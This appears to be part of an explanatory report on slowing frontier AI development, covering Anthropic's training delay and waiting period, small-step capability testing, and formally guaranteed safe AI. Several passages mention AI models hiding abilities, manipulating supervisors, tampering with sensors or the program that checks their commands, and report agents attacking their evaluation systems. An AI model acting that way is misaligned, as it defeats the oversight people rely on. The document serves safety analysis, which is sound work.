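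Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will wait longer if its safety and security work isn't good enough by then, and small-scale research continues in the meantime, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report on the essay. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* quotes Amodei as saying that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the delay.

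Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has used the time partly to fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and that it is moving over 100 more employees to safety work. Before the company uses a significant new algorithm in training, it also assesses how the algorithm would affect safety and monitorability. That check could catch a design that makes a model's reasoning harder to follow, while OpenAI's safety case for reinforcement learning would come too late to change the design.

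Anthropic is also testing a 14-day waiting period. CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* explains that the period begins when Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During this period, staff may not use the model for research that would make future models more capable. They may use it for safety and security research once they have confirmed that this is safe.

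Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. He would like the law to require a wait of about 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend.

### How much a waiting period slows things down

A 14-day wait would currently slow Anthropic's research only slightly, because its researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose the old model makes them 1.8 times as productive as they would be without AI, and the new one would make them twice as productive. During the wait, they would do work that would take 25.2 days without AI, instead of 28. Once they could use the new model, they would make up the 2.8-day difference in 1.4 days.

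The wait would have much more effect if AI systems began building their successors quickly. If each generation depended on the one before it, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, however fast the models worked. A 60-day wait would allow six, and a 90-day wait four. Amodei can therefore reasonably call the wait a speed limit, even though it hardly slows the company today. METR found in November that AI was already helping Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast, though people are still part of the process.

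A waiting period also gives outsiders time to examine a model before work on its successor begins. Apollo Research had three days to test Astra, so 14 days would be a considerable improvement. But METR took 52 days to review one section of one Anthropic report. A reviewer who needed that long could finish within Amodei's 60 to 90 days, but not within the period Anthropic is trying out.

Six weeks is a meaningful sacrifice for a company whose closest American competitors are often only a few months behind or ahead. But it is just 6% to 12% of the extra year or two for alignment research that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the risk.

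### A slower step is not a smaller one

Neither measure makes the next model more like the last one. When Anthropic starts pretraining in January, the new model could differ from its predecessor as much as if training had started in November, or even more, since researchers will have had six more weeks to improve the method. An assessor would have more time, but no better reason to trust evidence from earlier models.

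Smaller steps would help with that. In an earlier illustration, a model that succeeds at each step of a 20-step attack 90% of the time has a 12% chance of finishing the attack, and a successor that succeeds 97% of the time has a 54% chance. Suppose the developer has decided to stop when the chance of finishing reaches 25%. If it tests only the finished successor, it discovers that the model is far past that limit. If it pauses to test each time the success rate per step rises by one percentage point, it gets these results:

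| Success at each step | Success at the whole attack |
|---|---|
| 90% | 12% |
| 91% | 15% |
| 92% | 19% |
| 93% | 23% |
| 94% | 29% |

It would stop at 94%, with the danger only slightly above the line. Each version would also be close enough to the last for most of the old evidence to apply, as with small changes to a trusted aircraft. But this requires more testing, because the developer would need hundreds of attempts at each stage to tell 23% from 29% with much confidence.

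Small steps don't help if the ability appears within one of them. For example, between two tests, the model might learn the one part of the attack that it had always failed. More frequent tests let people notice the ability sooner, but they can't provide a warning if there is no intermediate stage to observe.

They also wouldn't reveal an ability that isn't on the list. A developer who tests for cyberattacks every week won't learn from those tests that a model has become unusually good at manipulating its supervisors. Unless the model hides such an ability, limited use between steps gives staff some chance of noticing it, as it did with OpenAI's long-running model.

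### Objections to Anthropic's plan

Most of Amodei's critics think the plan is too weak. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts companies can build AI safely but doesn't explain why he believes this, or how Anthropic would realise if it stopped being true. Mowshowitz wants a much better safety case. He also doubts that required risk assessments and audits would have much effect, because companies could comply on paper while ignoring the spirit of the requirements.

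Anthropic can also reverse its own measures at any time. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic said in the filing for its share sale that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Amodei's proposed law would remove much of that freedom by letting an authority stop the training or use of a model whose safeguards didn't match its capabilities. This is close to OpenAI's second principle.

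Turning this into law may be difficult. After Amodei's September essay, Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the ideas about pacing were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become policy language, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak argues that people can stay in control by using aligned AI to contain misaligned AI. thezvi's *Being Against Handoverism* points out that this would need a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

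A law that imposes a waiting period would at least have to define which models advance the frontier and which research counts as making future models more capable. Some research, such as work on a tool that finds errors in training data, could serve safety and capability equally well.

### Guaranteed safe AI

A proof can cover cases that nobody has tested, so it could in principle support a claim about a model's behaviour in new situations. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out a programme for obtaining such proofs in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three components:

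- A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

The guarantee may put an upper limit on the probability of harm rather than rule harm out. Either way, it is about the world model, and it applies to the real world only as far as that model is accurate.

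A small example shows how such a guarantee can work. An AI system controls the pump and drain of a reservoir, which overflows above 100 units. In the world model, each minute the pump adds u units (at most 5), rain adds at most 1, and the drain removes d units (at most 2). The specification is that the level never exceeds 100.

The engineers put a short program between the AI and the equipment. If the level is now x, the program lets a command through only when

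x + u + 1 − d ≤ 100

Otherwise the program shuts the pump and opens the drain fully. For example, if the level is 97 and the AI sends a command to pump in 4 units with the drain closed, the level could reach 102, so the program blocks the command. A minute later, the level is at most 97 + 1 − 2 = 96.

To prove that the reservoir never overflows, the engineers assume that the level is at most 100 and consider the next minute. If the program allows the command, the check ensures that the new level is at most 100. If it blocks the command, the new level is at most x + 1 − 2, which is at most 99. So if the level starts at or below 100, it never rises above 100.

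The proof depends on the short program, not on how the AI works. It holds however capable the AI is, and even if the AI is trying to cause a flood, so engineers could replace the AI with a far more capable one without redoing the proof. Katz and colleagues proved properties of the ACAS Xu networks themselves, so they would have to repeat their work after any retraining. Checking each command also avoids having to predict what a large network will do, and Melo and colleagues recommend a similar approach.

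Capability can still matter because the proof depends on assumptions. The proof fails if a storm brings 3 units of rain a minute, the drain sticks, or the sensor gives a false reading. Engineers can deal with ordinary faults of this kind, but a more capable AI might find a flaw in the program that checks its commands, or a way to interfere with the sensor. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked the systems around their evaluation. The developer would need a separate argument that the AI can't do the same here, and a jump in capability could invalidate that argument.

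### A specification nobody can write

Suppose a government ministry uses a general-purpose model to write briefings. One danger on Anthropic's list is that a model might distort decisions in a major government, so the ministry wants a proof that its model will not.

The specification would have to define a distorted decision. Lying would count, but a model could also influence a minister by choosing whether to mention a real risk in the first paragraph or the ninth, or by leaving out one of four options. Honest briefings are meant to influence decisions too. To separate proper from improper influence, the specification would need to state what the minister should have been told, which is often the matter in dispute.

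The world model would be no easier to build. It would have to predict how particular officials react to particular sentences, what they already know, and whom they will talk to before they decide. No equation constrains these predictions the way the rainfall limit constrains predictions about the reservoir.

The ministry could choose narrower claims that engineers can prove, for instance that the software sends briefings only to named officials and cannot alter the ministry's records. These guarantees would be worth having because they would rule out some of the ways a model could do harm, but they would not prevent it from writing a misleading briefing.

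### Where the programme stands

Critics of guaranteed safe AI focus on this gap between bounded systems and general ones. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to mathematical models, and that nobody can model things like the human body accurately enough to get strong guarantees against the worst dangers from AI.

Supporters hope that AI systems will write much of the mathematics. This is plausible for proofs, because a simple program can check a proof whatever produced it. AI would help less with specifications and world models, which people have to compare with the real world. The engineers who checked ACAS Xu found that one of their properties was wrong, even though the system had only five inputs. If an AI wrote a million-line world model, reviewers might miss an accidental error, or a gap that a misaligned AI had left on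 purpose.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has backed the approach through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple launched. But Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2026 safety arguments rely on tests, monitoring and containment rather than such proofs. Size is one obstacle to proofs about the model itself. The hypothetical frontier model in Buhl and colleagues' sample case has about 77 million times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network.

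Mathematical guarantees therefore look most useful for systems that AI might control or attack, such as reservoirs, power stations and the software around a sandbox. A developer could prove that one part of its containment works as specified, and focus more of its testing on the parts it can't describe mathematically.

### Which premise each proposal attacks

According to the argument from capability jumps, a jump can invalidate a developer's list of hazards, its old evidence and its tests. Limits on capability, slower steps and mathematical guarantees would each make a different part of that argument fail.

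| Proposal | Premise it attacks | Where the difficulty returns |
|---|---|---|
| Shared limits | That the next jump will happen before developers are ready for it | When developers pass the limit, or gain capability in ways it doesn't measure |
| Smaller steps | That evidence from one model doesn't apply to the next | When an ability appears within one step |
| Mathematical guarantees | That developers must infer behaviour from tests | When nobody can write the specification or an accurate world model |

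Anthropic's delay and waiting period don't fit neatly into the table because they don't change the size of the step. They give developers and reviewers more time to list hazards and run tests, which helps if they can finish the work in that time.

The proposals also differ in how they deal with a hazard that nobody has thought of. Specifications and small-step testing can both miss it, because someone has to choose what to forbid or test. A shared limit on capability can hold back unknown abilities along with known ones. But before developers agree to lift the limit, they have to judge whether their monitors would catch misconduct that uses an ability no model has yet shown.
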